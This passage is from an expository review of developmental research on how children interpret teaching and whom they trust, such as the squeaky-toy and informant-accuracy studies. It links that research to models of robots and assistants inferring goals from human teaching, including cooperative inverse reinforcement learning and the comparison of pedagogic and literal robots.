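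The interrupted and naive demonstrations are the most informative part of the experiment, because they included the outward cues of teaching but gave children no good reason to conclude that the squeak was all the toy did. In both, the adult addressed the child and drew attention to the squeak. But an adult who has to rush off might have had more to show, and one who has just found the toy can't know whether it does anything else. The cues alone were therefore not enough to make children stop looking for other functions. The children seem to have considered whether the adult knew the toy and had finished showing it.

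An interruption should weaken the inference that the toy only squeaks, but not remove it entirely. In the worked example, when the toy has both functions, a first-round teacher plans to show only the squeak a quarter of the time and both functions half the time. If she might start with either function and something stops her after one, the learner sees a lone squeak half the time. Belief in "squeak only" is then 67%, compared with 50% after an accident and 80% after a finished lesson. The share of time children spent on the squeaker follows the same order, but the number of functions they found does not. Bonawitz and colleagues compared the taught children with the average of the other groups, so we can't tell from their tests whether an interrupted lesson and an accident have the same effect.

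A user who corrects the flour in an assistant's bread recipe and then says "sorry, have to go" is like the interrupted teacher, while a user who has never baked bread is more like the naive one. If either user doesn't mention the oven temperature, the assistant has little reason to conclude that it is right.

### Overhearing a lesson

A good teacher chooses examples to suit the pupil, so someone who overhears the lesson can draw the same conclusions as the pupil only if the two started with similar beliefs. Bonawitz and colleagues call this the "similar priors" assumption. They tested it in a second experiment with 64 preschoolers and the same toy.

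The experimenter taught one group of children directly. A second group watched from about two metres away while she taught another child, and a third while she taught their own parent. A fourth group watched her say "I like to make my toy squeak" and pull the tube for her own amusement. Each group had 16 children.

| | Taught directly | Saw a child taught | Saw a parent taught | Saw the adult amuse herself |
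|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Different kinds of action tried | 3.13 | 3.94 | 5.31 | 5.13 |
| Share of playing time spent on the squeaker | 52% | 60% | 37% | 36% |

Children who saw another child being taught explored about as little as children who were taught directly, but those who saw a parent being taught explored freely. This time, total playing time did not differ reliably between the groups.

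The children may have paid more attention to an unfamiliar child than to their own parent. Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule this out, but they point out that children who watched the parent's lesson were just as likely to learn about the squeak. It is also unclear whether the children thought adults know more or less about toys than children do. Either belief would make a lesson for an adult a poor guide to what a child needs to hear.

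The same caution applies when an assistant reads corrections meant for somebody else. Suppose a head baker's notes on a colleague's recipe mention only the flour. The colleague may know that everyone in that kitchen sets the oven in Celsius, so the baker didn't need to mention it. An assistant that doesn't know this shouldn't take the baker's silence as approval of Fahrenheit.

### Does it take schooling?

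Children who attend preschool get a lot of practice at being taught, and adults often reward them for repeating what they have learned. *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration* (Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the inference depends on that experience. American two-year-olds played with a felt toy that had four functions, including a beeper. They spent 66% of their playing time on the beeper after a lesson, compared with 48% after an interrupted lesson and 47% after an accidental demonstration. The taught children also tried fewer kinds of action than the other groups, including one that saw no demonstration.

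The researchers then compared 30 American children with 36 from Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, aged two to about three and a half. In these villages, adults rarely teach young children directly and expect them to learn by watching. The experimenter either showed the child what the toy did or pressed the beeper absent-mindedly while talking on the phone. Mayan children tried 4.2 kinds of action on average after the lesson and 5.4 after the phone call. American children averaged 2.9 and 5.5. The difference between the two countries was not reliable, but a study of this size could easily miss a real one.

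Experience may still play a part. Among the Mayan children who received the lesson, the older half spent 85% of their time on the beeper and the younger half 49%. The American children showed no such difference with age. Mayan adults talk to children more as the children get older, so the older ones may have learned what to expect from a lesson. Shneidman and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the study included so few children.

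*Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* suggests that teaching may be rare among hunter-gatherers after early childhood partly because of this drawback, since a mobile way of life rewards flexibility. This is a conjecture, and the toy experiments don't test it.

### When the child finds the function first

In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, Zsoldos and Király (2025) repeated parts of the museum experiment with 148 Hungarian preschoolers and a new toy. On average, taught children tried 4.44 kinds of action, compared with 6.16 after an interrupted lesson, and found 0.72 other functions, compared with 1.34. In the main analysis, the difference in functions missed the stricter threshold set to account for running two tests, but taught children found reliably fewer functions than children who played without any intervention. Again, the groups did not differ reliably in playing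 time. The finding that teaching narrows exploration has therefore held up better than the claim that taught children give up sooner.

Zsoldos and Király also included a condition resembling feedback to an assistant. Some children explored the toy by themselves until they found something it did. The adult then took it away, said "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" and gave it back. These children spent 53% of their time on the function they had found, about as much as the taught children spent on theirs. But they tried 5.75 kinds of action and found 1.09 other functions. Neither figure differed reliably from the results for children left alone.

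One explanation, from pedagogical sampling, is that the adult's failure to mention the other functions meant little because the child had determined which one came up. Zsoldos and Király instead emphasize that praise marks a discovery as important while leaving the child free to explore. Their result is somewhat ambiguous, because when they pooled the groups, children who had received either kind of instruction tried fewer kinds of action than the rest (5.09 versus 6.12).

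A correction falls between a demonstration and this sort of feedback. The assistant wrote the recipe, so its choices determined what the user could object to, but the user chose which faults to mention. The assistant can learn something from what the user didn't mention, but less than it could from a recipe the user had written to teach it.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Trusting a teacher can also lead children to copy steps that contribute nothing to the result, such as tapping a box before opening it. Pedagogical sampling can explain this *over-imitation* too. A helpful teacher would leave out useless steps, so if she taps the box, the child infers that the tap probably matters.

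Buchsbaum and colleagues tested this explanation in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences is influenced by statistical and pedagogical evidence* (2011). Preschoolers watched an adult perform several series of actions on a toy, and only some of the series made it work. The pattern of successes suggested that a shorter series might be enough. Children were more likely to copy the whole series when the adult presented herself as a knowledgeable teacher than when she seemed not to know how the toy worked. The evidence about the toy was the same in both cases, so the children must have taken into account how the adult presented herself.

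Lyons, Young and Keil had offered a different explanation in *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007). They argued that children automatically treat each of an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object as part of how the object works. The children in their experiments kept copying useless steps even after direct warnings. If this account is right, children can over-imitate an adult who isn't teaching.

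Children may also copy a pointless step for social reasons, such as thinking it is the proper way to do things or wanting to get on with the adult. Shneidman and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in the toy experiments, where a child who plays only with the beeper may think the toy has no other functions, that beeping is the most fun, or that playing any other way isn't allowed.

The evidence doesn't favour a single cause of over-imitation. Buchsbaum and colleagues show that teaching can increase it, but the Chinese preschoolers studied by Wang and Meltzoff copied pointless acts just as faithfully without ostensive cues. Teaching can also make children persist with an inefficient method. In experiments that Zsoldos and Király cite, children kept using such a method after an adult had taught it to them, even when they had since seen someone who wasn't addressing them use a better one.

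An assistant can mistake a user's habit for a lesson when the user rewrites a sentence. Suppose the user replaces "one cup of flour" with "120 g flour, sifted" because they always write it that way. An assistant that assumes every change was meant to teach will start specifying sifted flour in every recipe.

### When a teacher leaves something out

A learner who assumes a teacher has shown everything relevant can be misled if the teacher leaves something out. Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, compare this to how people interpret speech. Listeners who hear "the boy ate some of the cookies" assume he didn't eat them all, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". The sentence is still true if he ate every one, but it is misleading. A teacher who shows only one of a toy's four functions misleads in the same way, by implying that the toy has no others.

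Gweon and Asaba tested whether children think less of a teacher who leaves out information. Children watched videos in which an adult discovered that a toy had either one function or four. A puppet who claimed to know all about the toy then showed Elmo just one function, and the children rated the puppet's helpfulness from 0 to 20. Six- and seven-year-olds gave the puppet an average of 15.3 when the toy had one function and 8.3 when it had four.

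Four- and five-year-olds noticed the omission only if they had first rated a puppet who showed everything. Five-year-olds who saw that puppet first gave it 16.3 and gave the puppet who left things out 10.3. When the puppet who left things out came first, their ratings of the two didn't differ reliably. The researchers excluded 34 four- and five-year-olds who failed a check on whether they could use the rating scale, but including them gave the same pattern. In a later test, 23 of 32 four-year-olds chose the puppet who showed everything when asked which of the two had done a better job.

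Children draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out years before they can reliably judge whether the teacher has left out too much. Two-year-olds in the beeper experiment already explored less after a lesson, so an incomplete lesson can mislead children that young.

Older children can also adjust to a teacher who leaves things out. Gweon and Asaba describe a 2014 study in which six- and seven-year-olds watched a teacher show one function of a toy that turned out to have either one function or four. The same teacher then showed them one function of a new toy. Children explored the new toy more widely if the teacher had left out functions of the first one.

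## How do children decide whose word to take?

Eye contact and phrases like "watch this" show a child that an adult means to teach her, but she may still learn something false because the adult may be mistaken or lying. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* gives the example of a companion who points at a flower and says "look at this gorgeous sobralia". The listener can conclude that such flowers are called sobralias only if she trusts the speaker to be competent and honest.

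The user who says the bridge opened in 1934 may likewise be trying to teach the assistant but have the date wrong. Children face this problem every day and handle it partly through *selective trust*, which means believing some informants more than others, for instance those who have been right before.

### Keeping track of mistakes

Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, used a design that many later experiments copied. Two people name things the child already knows, such as a ball and a cup, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The child then sees an unfamiliar object. The experimenter asks which person the child would like to ask about it or, after the two people have given it different made-up names, which name the child believes.

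Koenig and Harris ran three experiments with 119 preschoolers in all. When one speaker named objects correctly and another got the names wrong, such as by calling a ball a shoe, four-year-olds sided with the accurate speaker but three-year-olds did not. When the unreliable speaker instead admitted to not knowing the names, both ages preferred the speaker who knew. Three-year-olds apparently understood "I don't know" better than they understood a wrong name.

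In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007), Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues varied how often each informant erred, because few people are always right or always wrong. Children watched films in which two women each named four familiar objects and then disagreed about the names of new ones. The table shows how often children believed the more accurate woman's name for a new object. Guessing would give 50%.

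| Accuracy of the two informants | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (first experiment) | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (second experiment) | 55% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% | 51% | 62% |

Three-year-olds did better than chance only when one of the women had made no mistakes. They seem to have distrusted anyone who made even one mistake, so a woman who was right three times out of four looked no better to them than one who was never right. Some of them complained that both were "not very good".

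Four-year-olds beat chance with every pair, so they must have tracked how often each woman erred, at least roughly. But when choosing whom to ask in the 75% and 25% pair, they picked the better informant only 53% of the time, no better than guessing.

Pasquini and colleagues could not tell whether the four-year-olds counted mistakes or judged what share of the answers were wrong. A child who only counted mistakes would trust someone who got four out of eight answers wrong no more than someone who got four out of four wrong. An assistant should use the share. If it counted mistakes, it would come to distrust the people who talk to it most. If it followed the three-year-olds' rule, it would soon distrust nearly everyone.

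### Knowledgeable or nice

Children also care whether an informant is pleasant. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 88 experiments with three- to six-year-olds, from 51 studies, in three meta-analyses. An informant's knowledge and positive social characteristics each had a medium-to-large effect on whom children trusted. Four-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to believe the knowledgeable informant.

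The third meta-analysis covered experiments in which one informant knew more but had negative social characteristics, and the other knew less but had positive ones. Three-year-olds showed no preference between the two, while children aged four to six consistently preferred the more knowledgeable informant.

Individual experiments don't all fit that pattern. Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, cite a 2013 study in which preschoolers more often believed nice people with no expertise than mean experts. But in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, an adult broke promises to three- and four-year-olds. The children became less willing to share with her or wait for her, but they believed what she told them as much as before. So even some three-year-olds can distinguish between someone who breaks promises and someone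 who gives false information.

Children may also treat people more leniently than machines. *Living in a digital ecology* tested 180 Chinese preschoolers, who learned new words from a person, a robot or a voice assistant. Their trust in the machines depended on past accuracy, but they generally trusted people, even those who had been wrong.

### A model of knowledge and intent

An informant can mislead a child through ignorance or on purpose. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built a model in which the learner works out three things at once: the true label of an object (s), whether the informant is knowledgeable (k), and whether she is helpful (h). In these equations h stands for helpfulness, not for a hypothesis. After hearing the label ℓ, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

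P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) P(s) P(k) P(h)

The likelihood depends on what the informant believes, which the learner can't see. The learner therefore adds up the possibilities over every belief b she might hold:

P(ℓ | s, k, h) = Σ P(ℓ | b, h) P(b | k, s)

A knowledgeable informant always believes the true label. An ignorant one believes any of the n possible labels with probability 1/n. What she then says depends on her intent:

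P(ℓ | b, h) ∝ P(b | ℓ, h)^h

This has the same form as the teacher's equation in the model of pedagogical sampling, with helpfulness, h, in place of α. When h is 1, the informant favours labels that lead the learner to share her belief. When h is −1, the exponent reverses her preferences, so she favours labels that lead the learner away from her belief.

A child who already knows that an object is a ball can use what an informant calls it to judge the informant. If the object is new, the child has to judge the label and the informant together.

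In a simplified case, there are four possible labels and the informant is certainly honest. The learner thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the informant is knowledgeable. A knowledgeable informant gives the right label, and one who isn't has a one in four chance of guessing it, so the probability that the label is right is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70.

If she has already named one familiar object correctly, the chance that she is knowledgeable rises to 0.6 / 0.70 ≈ 0.86, and the chance that her next label is right rises to 0.89. If she got the familiar object wrong, she can't be knowledgeable, because an honest person who knows the label always gives it correctly. Her next label is then a guess, with a 0.25 chance of being right.

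Even if she named the next hundred objects correctly, the learner would still put her at 0.25, because this version of the model allows only people who know everything and people who know nothing. The full version by Shafto and colleagues allows degrees of knowledge by giving each informant her own rate of knowing the answer, from 0 to 1. The learner starts with a beta distribution over that rate, which has an average and a strength. The greater the strength, the more evidence it takes to change the learner's estimate.

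The table below shows the chance that an honest informant's next label is right after four earlier answers. Both columns start from an average of 0.6, and the last column uses a strength of 1.

| Earlier answers | She knows everything or nothing | She knows some things |
|---|---|---|
| Four right | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| Three right, one wrong | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| One right, three wrong | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Four wrong | 0.25 | 0.34 |

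A learner that treats knowledge as all-or-nothing can distinguish only a perfect informant from everybody else, as Pasquini's three-year-olds did. If the learner instead allows for degrees of knowledge, it ranks all four informants, more or less as the four-year-olds did. A single mistake then lowers an informant's score from 0.70 to 0.48, and three right answers in a row bring it back to 0.71.

### What changes between three and four

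Shafto and colleagues fitted the full model to four sets of experiments, including Pasquini's. For four-year-olds, the best fit came from priors of 0.6 for both knowledge and helpfulness, and the model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.82. The 0.6 is approximate, since fitting two of the experiments separately gave values from 0.5 to 0.7. These children seem to have expected people to be knowledgeable and helpful, but only weakly.

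The model also accounts for children's trust in majorities. In one of the experiments, three people pointed to the same unfamiliar object and a fourth pointed to another. Eaves and Shafto calculate that three people guessing independently among three objects would all agree only one time in nine. Agreement is therefore evidence that the three know the answer, provided they haven't copied one another.

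Three- and four-year-olds differed most in an experiment by Mascaro and Sperber (2009). While the child watched, a puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet. The experimenter then warned the child that the puppet always told lies, and the puppet pointed to a cup. Four-year-olds chose the other cup about 77% of the time, while three-year-olds kept choosing the cup the puppet pointed to.

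To match the three-year-olds' behaviour across the experiments, the model needed a prior of 0.9 for helpfulness, with a strength of 3, compared with 1 for the four-year-olds. On this account, three-year-olds are so sure that people mean well that a warning hardly affects them, and their assumptions about intent change by age four.

The method favoured that conclusion. Shafto and colleagues set the three-year-olds' average for knowledge to the four-year-olds' value and searched only for the best helpfulness value, so this analysis couldn't have found a change in what children assume about knowledge. They also point out that three-year-olds may not understand the word "liar", and call the result "not definitive".

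Eaves and Shafto's later analysis deals with both problems. It covers 24 experimental conditions from 11 studies, with participants from eight months old to adulthood, and allows assumptions about both knowledge and helpfulness to vary. It leaves out experiments in which somebody tells the child that an informant is a liar, though it includes one in which an informant pointed to the wrong cup ten times in a row and repeatedly fooled three-year-olds but not four-year-olds. Eaves and Shafto again found a clear change with age in reasoning about intent and no appreciable change in reasoning about knowledge.

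That makes the explanation more convincing. But infant studies measure where babies look, while preschool studies use children's answers to questions, so it is hard to separate the effects of age from those of method.

### Learning what the teacher thinks

Eaves and Shafto also build pedagogical sampling into the model of trust. In their version, an informant with belief b chooses an action a according to

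P(a | b) ∝ L(b | a) if she is helpful, or 1 − L(b | a) if she is not

where L(b | a) is how strongly the learner would believe b after seeing a. A helpful informant teaches what she believes, which may not be true. The learner therefore has to work out what she believes from what she shows, and then judge from her knowledge whether to believe it too.

Ordinary pedagogical reasoning is the special case in which the learner is certain that the teacher is knowledgeable and helpful. Eaves and Shafto describe natural pedagogy as the theory that infants start with this certainty and have to learn to relax it.

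This separation is useful for an assistant. "It was 1934" is excellent evidence that the user believes the bridge opened in 1934, but much weaker evidence that it did. "No, grams" is nearly as good evidence of the truth as of the user's belief, because people usually know which units they want. An assistant can therefore take a user's word on the recipe's units while checking what the same user says about the bridge.

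An assistant can also conclude less from a user's silence when it is unsure whether the user is teaching carefully. In the baker example, a user who wanted metric units throughout would mention only the flour with probability 0.1 if they were a careful teacher, and 0.8 if they just objected to whatever caught their eye. If the assistant gives the careful teacher a probability of 0.6, the chance that a user who wanted metric throughout would mention only the flour is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. The probability that Fahrenheit is fine is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.19) ≈ 72%, compared with 56% on the literal reading and 91% on the pedagogic one.

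### Didn't know or didn't say

A teacher who shows only one of a toy's four functions may be withholding the others or may not know them. In *Didn't know, or didn't show?*, Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon tested whether preschoolers take this difference into account. Thirty-four children, with an average age of five, watched videos of five teachers and rated each from 0 to 20. Every child first saw a teacher who knew and taught all four functions, and heard that this was excellent teaching. The other teachers differed in how many functions they had discovered and how many they taught.

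Children rated a teacher who left out some of a toy's functions higher if she had never found them than if she knew about them. The children had to infer what each teacher knew from watching her explore the toy. They also gave lower ratings to teachers who left out more. But any teacher who left out functions, even one who had taught everything she knew, scored lower than the teacher who showed them all.

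The children did not care whether a teacher had shown the toy's more interesting functions or its duller ones, although adults do in a similar task. Bass and colleagues suggest that the difference may have been too subtle for the children, or that they thought the teacher had a reason for her choice.

Children can even prefer a teacher who leaves things out. Bass and colleagues describe a 2014 study with a toy that had 20 buttons, only three of which did anything. Children preferred a teacher who pressed just those three to one who also demonstrated the other 17, as long as the pupil already expected most of the buttons not to work.

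An assistant that later finds the oven temperature was also wrong could make the same allowance. If the baker knew about ovens and had read the whole recipe, the assistant should rely less on that baker's silence in future. But if the baker had never used an oven in Celsius, their failure to correct the temperature is weak evidence of how carefully they correct things they do understand.

### Reasoning about minds or following rules

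These models are based on the assumption that children reason about what other people know and want, but simpler rules, such as "believe whoever was right last time", could produce much of the same behaviour. Children's judgements do not always look like careful reasoning about knowledge. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out that three- to five-year-olds learn new words more readily from a strong or attractive person than from a weak or unattractive one. Young children also expect nice people to be clever.

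Pasquini and colleagues found some support for the simpler view. They showed children a crayon box that turned out to contain candles, then asked what someone who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. Once age was taken into account, children's understanding that other people can hold false beliefs did not predict how well they chose informants. The 18 children who got every question about the box wrong still chose informants better than chance overall. However, the test was hard enough that even four-year-olds did no better than guessing, so it may have missed some children's understanding.

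Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, designed an experiment in which the obvious rules for choosing whom to trust would fail. The experimenter told four- and five-year-olds that one of two puppets had peeked under three cups. One puppet named the toy animal under a cup before lifting the cup to look, while the other looked first and then named the animal. Both did this with two cups and were right each time, so a child who only counted correct answers would have trusted them equally.

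Of 64 children, 69% said that the puppet who spoke first had peeked, and 75% said that he knew what was under the third cup. In another experiment, the puppets disagreed about the third cup, and 24 of 32 children believed the one who had spoken before looking, though nobody had asked them to think about who knew what.

It is less clear whether children track exactly what somebody knows. When the experimenter secretly swapped the animal under the third cup, 62.5% of another 64 children still said that the first puppet knew what was there. They took about two seconds longer to answer this question than to say who had peeked, perhaps because neither puppet knew and they had to pick one. When Aboody and colleagues asked a new group which puppet they would like to tell about the swap, the children split almost evenly. They may have realized that both puppets needed to be told, but some may have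 wanted to avoid the one who had peeked.

The puppets seemed equally good on the surface, so the study shows that four- and five-year-olds can reason about knowledge, not that they usually do. Aboody and colleagues accept that children also rely on superficial cues. The difference between accuracy and knowledge also matters when an assistant keeps a record of a user's corrections. A user who gives the right date after reading it in a source the assistant has just quoted resembles the puppet who looked first. The correction is accurate, but it is weak evidence of what the user would know unaided.

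### Wrong but sure

A person who says "I'm guessing" and is wrong has at least judged their own knowledge correctly. Somebody whose confidence matches what they know is *calibrated*, and there is more reason to believe them the next time they express confidence. In the 2026 preprint *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues tested whether adults and children take calibration into account.

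In the first experiment, 296 adults met a cartoon character who recommended one of two blocks for making a machine play music. She said either that she knew which block worked or that she was guessing. For some participants, the recommended block then failed six times out of six, and the other block worked every time. She came back with two new blocks and said she knew which one worked. Adults were less likely to believe her if she had claimed to know the first time than if she had admitted to guessing.

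Other participants saw less decisive evidence. The recommended block worked on two of six tries, and the other on two of three. Those adults' responses did not clearly differ between the two versions of the character. They may have thought she knew what she was talking about but had been unlucky.

Gelpí and colleagues explain this with a model that adds calibration to the usual reasoning about knowledge. In the model, a calibrated person's stated confidence nearly always matches what they know about the case, while an uncalibrated person sounds sure or unsure at random. The learner uses the informant's record to estimate separately how knowledgeable and how well calibrated she is. This model predicted the adults' choices far better than versions that left out either calibration or general knowledge.

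Three-year-olds behaved very differently. Among 118 of them, those who had seen no evidence chose the block a woman recommended 85% of the time. Those who had seen it do worse than the other block chose it only 19% of the time, so they trusted what they had seen over her recommendation. Yet when she recommended one of two new blocks, about 80% followed her advice, and whether she had earlier claimed to know made no clear difference.

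For four-year-olds, the researchers used data from an earlier study by Bridgers and colleagues. The best model included accuracy but not calibration, though its lead over the full model only just met the standard for positive evidence. Other results suggest that four-year-olds do notice misplaced confidence. In experiments by Kushnir and Koenig, children this age were willing to believe somebody who had earlier admitted ignorance, but not somebody who had been confidently wrong.

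All these methods need a record of past answers and some way of checking them, and an assistant in its first conversation with a user has neither. In *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) found that when children have neither, they go by how much a speaker tells them. They tested 225 children aged 4 to 11. One speaker stated tautologies, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur". Another made informative claims the children couldn't check, such as "a dibleur is a bird". Even four-year-olds preferred to learn from the more informative speaker, and switched only when her claims were clearly false.

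By that rule, a new user who says "it was 1934" would earn more trust than one who says only "that's wrong". The rule makes some sense, since people who know a subject can usually say more about it, but a misremembered date is as specific as a correct one.

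## Is it safer for a machine to assume that it is being taught?

A child can look for eye contact, listen for "watch this" and remember who has been wrong before. A robot watching somebody make soup usually lacks these cues, so its designers have to decide in advance how it will interpret what it sees. Several groups of roboticists have argued that it should assume it is being taught.

### The case for expecting a teacher

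Robots often learn goals through *inverse reinforcement learning*: they watch what a person does and work out which goal would make those actions sensible. The usual version assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out that this assumption excludes much of what people do when they teach. Somebody making coffee efficiently doesn't stop to show where the spare supplies are, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

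"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" treats the situation as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both are scored by how well things turn out for the human, but only she knows what she wants. The rules don't mention teaching or learning, but both improve the score because a robot that knows her goal can do more for her.

In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the robot doesn't know it. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes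 that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. If she ignored the robot, she would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), found that people do make this kind of effort. In one experiment, 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Each of the three colours, orange, purple and cyan, could be safe or lose the player two points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Every player knew which colours were safe. Half the players earned points only for their own route. The researchers told the other half that someone would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn points equal to that person's score.

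The first group took efficient routes. The second group visited more of the safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available. They also doubled back to tiles they had already visited, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 in the first group. This didn't reduce the points they won for their own routes. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program learned the rules better from their routes than from the first group's, although it assumed nobody was teaching it.

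A person's teaching can help even a robot that doesn't expect it. In the paperclip game, expecting it would add nothing, because a robot that knew the person was teaching would still make 90 staples after she made two staples, and 50 paperclips and 50 staples after she made one of each.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, give an example in which the robot's expectation does matter. A simulated cook wants soup, but her robot helper initially believes she wants salad. The salad needs spinach and the soup doesn't. On her second turn, the cook waits. A robot that takes her literally keeps misjudging the recipe, while one that expects teaching reasons that a cook who wanted salad would have added spinach to make that clear, so it helps with the soup. Her pause resembles the baker's silence about the oven, but unlike the baker, this cook chooses her actions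 to inform the robot.

In games with four recipes, a cook who taught and a robot that expected teaching made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the cook didn't teach and the robot didn't expect her to. With a much more erratic cook, the figures fell to 29% and 24%. Both the cook and the robot differ between the two pairs, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the robot's expectation. The simulated cook also follows the same equation that the robot uses to interpret her.

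In a small pilot for *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) had twelve people cook with two virtual robots and told them which one expected to be taught. Ten preferred that robot, though it was clearly more successful only on the hardest task, which had five possible recipes. Many participants said they had behaved in much the same way with both robots, which suggests that people may teach whether or not the robot expects it. But most participants had technical backgrounds, and they knew they were working with a learner.

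### Which mistake is worse?

Milli and Dragan ask what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. In their lawn example, the robot starts with even odds on whether grass is allowed, then sees the human take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal human would still take the pavement half the time, but a pedagogic one never would. A literal robot therefore becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden, and a pedagogic robot becomes 100% sure.

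If she is teaching, the literal robot is only less confident than it could be, but if she isn't teaching and grass is allowed, the pedagogic robot has a one in two chance of becoming certain of something false.

To compare the costs, suppose the robot scores 1 for a right guess, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for asking her. (These scores are invented.) After seeing her take the pavement, the literal robot asks, because a guess would be right only 67% of the time. The pedagogic robot doesn't bother to ask. Their average scores are:

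| | Pedagogic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1 | 0.875 |
| Literal human | 0.75 | 0.8125 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings always come in this order, apart from ties, in any task where the human and the robot share the same payoff. Write U(H, R) for that payoff. Call the literal human H₀ and the pedagogic human H₁, and the literal and pedagogic robots R₀ and R₁. The proof needs three assumptions. R₀ is the best possible robot for H₀. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. And R₁ is the best possible robot for H₁. Then

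U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first step holds because no robot suits H₁ better than R₁. The second holds because H₁ is at least as good a partner for R₀ as H₀ is. The third holds because no robot suits H₀ better than R₀.

The human only has to do no worse with the literal robot when she tries to teach it than when she doesn't. She doesn't have to be rational or a perfect teacher, but the theorem doesn't cover a person whose attempts at teaching confuse the robot.

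In the second and fourth pairings, the robot's assumption about the person is wrong. Treating a teacher as literal is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher, so Milli and Dragan suggest that a robot that assumes people are literal may be safer to build.

### What the ranking leaves open

The theorem does favor the literal robot in the worst case. Each robot does worst with the literal human, and the literal robot does at least as well with her as the pedagogic robot does.

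But the comparison between the two mistakes changes the human as well as the robot, and a designer can choose only the robot. In the lawn example, when each robot is wrong about the human, the literal robot scores 0.125 more than the pedagogic robot. Half of that difference comes from the literal robot being paired with a human who is teaching, which would help it anyway.

For a designer, the relevant numbers are what the pedagogic robot gains with people who teach and what it loses with people who don't:

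G = U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)

L = U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)

If a share p of people teach, the pedagogic robot does better on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p is greater than L / (G + L). The theorem establishes that neither G nor L is negative, but not which is larger, so the break-even share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

The first of the table's four cases is the lawn. The next two use made-up payoffs, ordered as the theorem requires. The last comes from simulations by Malik and colleagues, who paired both kinds of robot with cooks who taught and cooks who didn't. All the cooks in this comparison sometimes chose badly, and the payoff is the share of games that ended with the right dish.

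| | U(H₁, R₁) | U(H₁, R₀) | U(H₀, R₀) | U(H₀, R₁) | Pedagogic robot wins if more than this share teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn, with asking | 1 | 0.875 | 0.8125 | 0.75 | 33% |
| Illustration A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Illustration B | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 9% |
| Simulated cooks | 0.969 | 0.752 | 0.484 | 0.409 | 26% |

In illustration A, the literal robot already learns most of what a teacher has to offer, and mistaking other people for teachers does a lot of harm. In illustration B, the literal robot misses much of what a teacher has to offer, and the same mistake does little harm. The ranking is the same in both illustrations, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

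The 26% for the simulated cooks is a rough guide, because these cooks planned their teaching for a robot that expected it, whereas the theorem's pedagogic human teaches a literal robot. The result also depends on which literal robot is used for comparison. The literal robot in the table allowed for cooks who sometimes choose badly. Another, which assumed that cooks never do, made the right dish 97% of the time with the same teaching cooks. This matched the pedagogic robot, so expecting to be taught had no advantage over this second literal robot.

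A robot can weigh both readings by how likely it thinks teaching is, instead of assuming one. The assistant did this when it put its confidence in Fahrenheit at 72%. On the lawn, a robot that gives teaching a 50% chance would be 80% sure that grass is forbidden after seeing the human take the pavement, so it would guess, because asking is worth only 0.75. At a one-third chance of teaching, its confidence is exactly 75%, which is why the break-even share is 33%. A robot that weighs both readings does at least as well on average as the other two, provided it is right about how many people teach and how they do it.

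### People who were trying to teach

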